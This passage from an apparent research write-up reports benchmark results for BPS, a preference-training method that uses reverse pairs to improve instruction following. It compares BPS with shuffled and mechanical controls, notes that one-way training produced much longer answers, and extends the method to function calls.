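The researchers also tested how well the trained models followed instructions. IFBench, like IFEval, checks precise constraints, and Multi-IF does so over three turns of conversation in eight languages. Two controls used the same number of reverse pairs. One shuffled the new requests so that they no longer matched the answers. The other changed the broken constraints mechanically, much as *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* does.

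| Test | Untrained (%) | Usual pairs only (%) | Shuffled requests (%) | Mechanical changes (%) | BPS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | 33.6 | 34.4 | 33.2 | 32.6 | 35.5 |
| IFEval | 87.2 | 87.4 | 88.3 | 88.6 | 90.3 |
| Multi-IF, turn 1 | 85.7 | 87.2 | 87.6 | 86.9 | 87.9 |
| Multi-IF, turn 2 | 78.1 | 75.8 | 77.4 | 77.9 | 79.2 |
| Multi-IF, turn 3 | 69.5 | 66.1 | 68.3 | 69.3 | 70.5 |

One-way training helped in the first turn but hurt in later ones, which BPS avoided. About half of BPS's 4.3-point advantage in the third turn also appears with shuffled requests, which contain no correct information about which answer fits which request. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from not always penalizing the same kind of answer. On IFBench, only the matched requests did better than one-way training.

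The gain on IFEval is probably smaller than the three points in the table. Over three further runs, BPS averaged 88.8% and one-way training 87.8%. On IFBench, an earlier checkpoint of the one-way model scored 36.2%, slightly more than BPS, though it did worse on Multi-IF and in tests of tool use.

Length may be one of the features the one-way model learned to favour. Its average answer on IFBench grew from 1,584 to 5,920 tokens, while the BPS model's reached 2,565. The researchers suggest that longer answers may be a way to cover more constraints.

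BPS had about two reverse pairs for every ten usual pairs. With three for every ten, the IFBench score fell to 32.8%, below the untrained model's. The 50% argument applies in full only when every usual pair has its reverse, and the team didn't test such a set.

The team also adapted the method to function calls, in which a model fills in the arguments of a command. The right and wrong calls used the same function and differed only in their arguments. The one-way model ranked 75.9% of cases correctly under the new request, and adding 51 reverse pairs raised this to 82.4%. The two calls look almost alike, so there is little style to learn, which may be why one-way training harmed the model much less.
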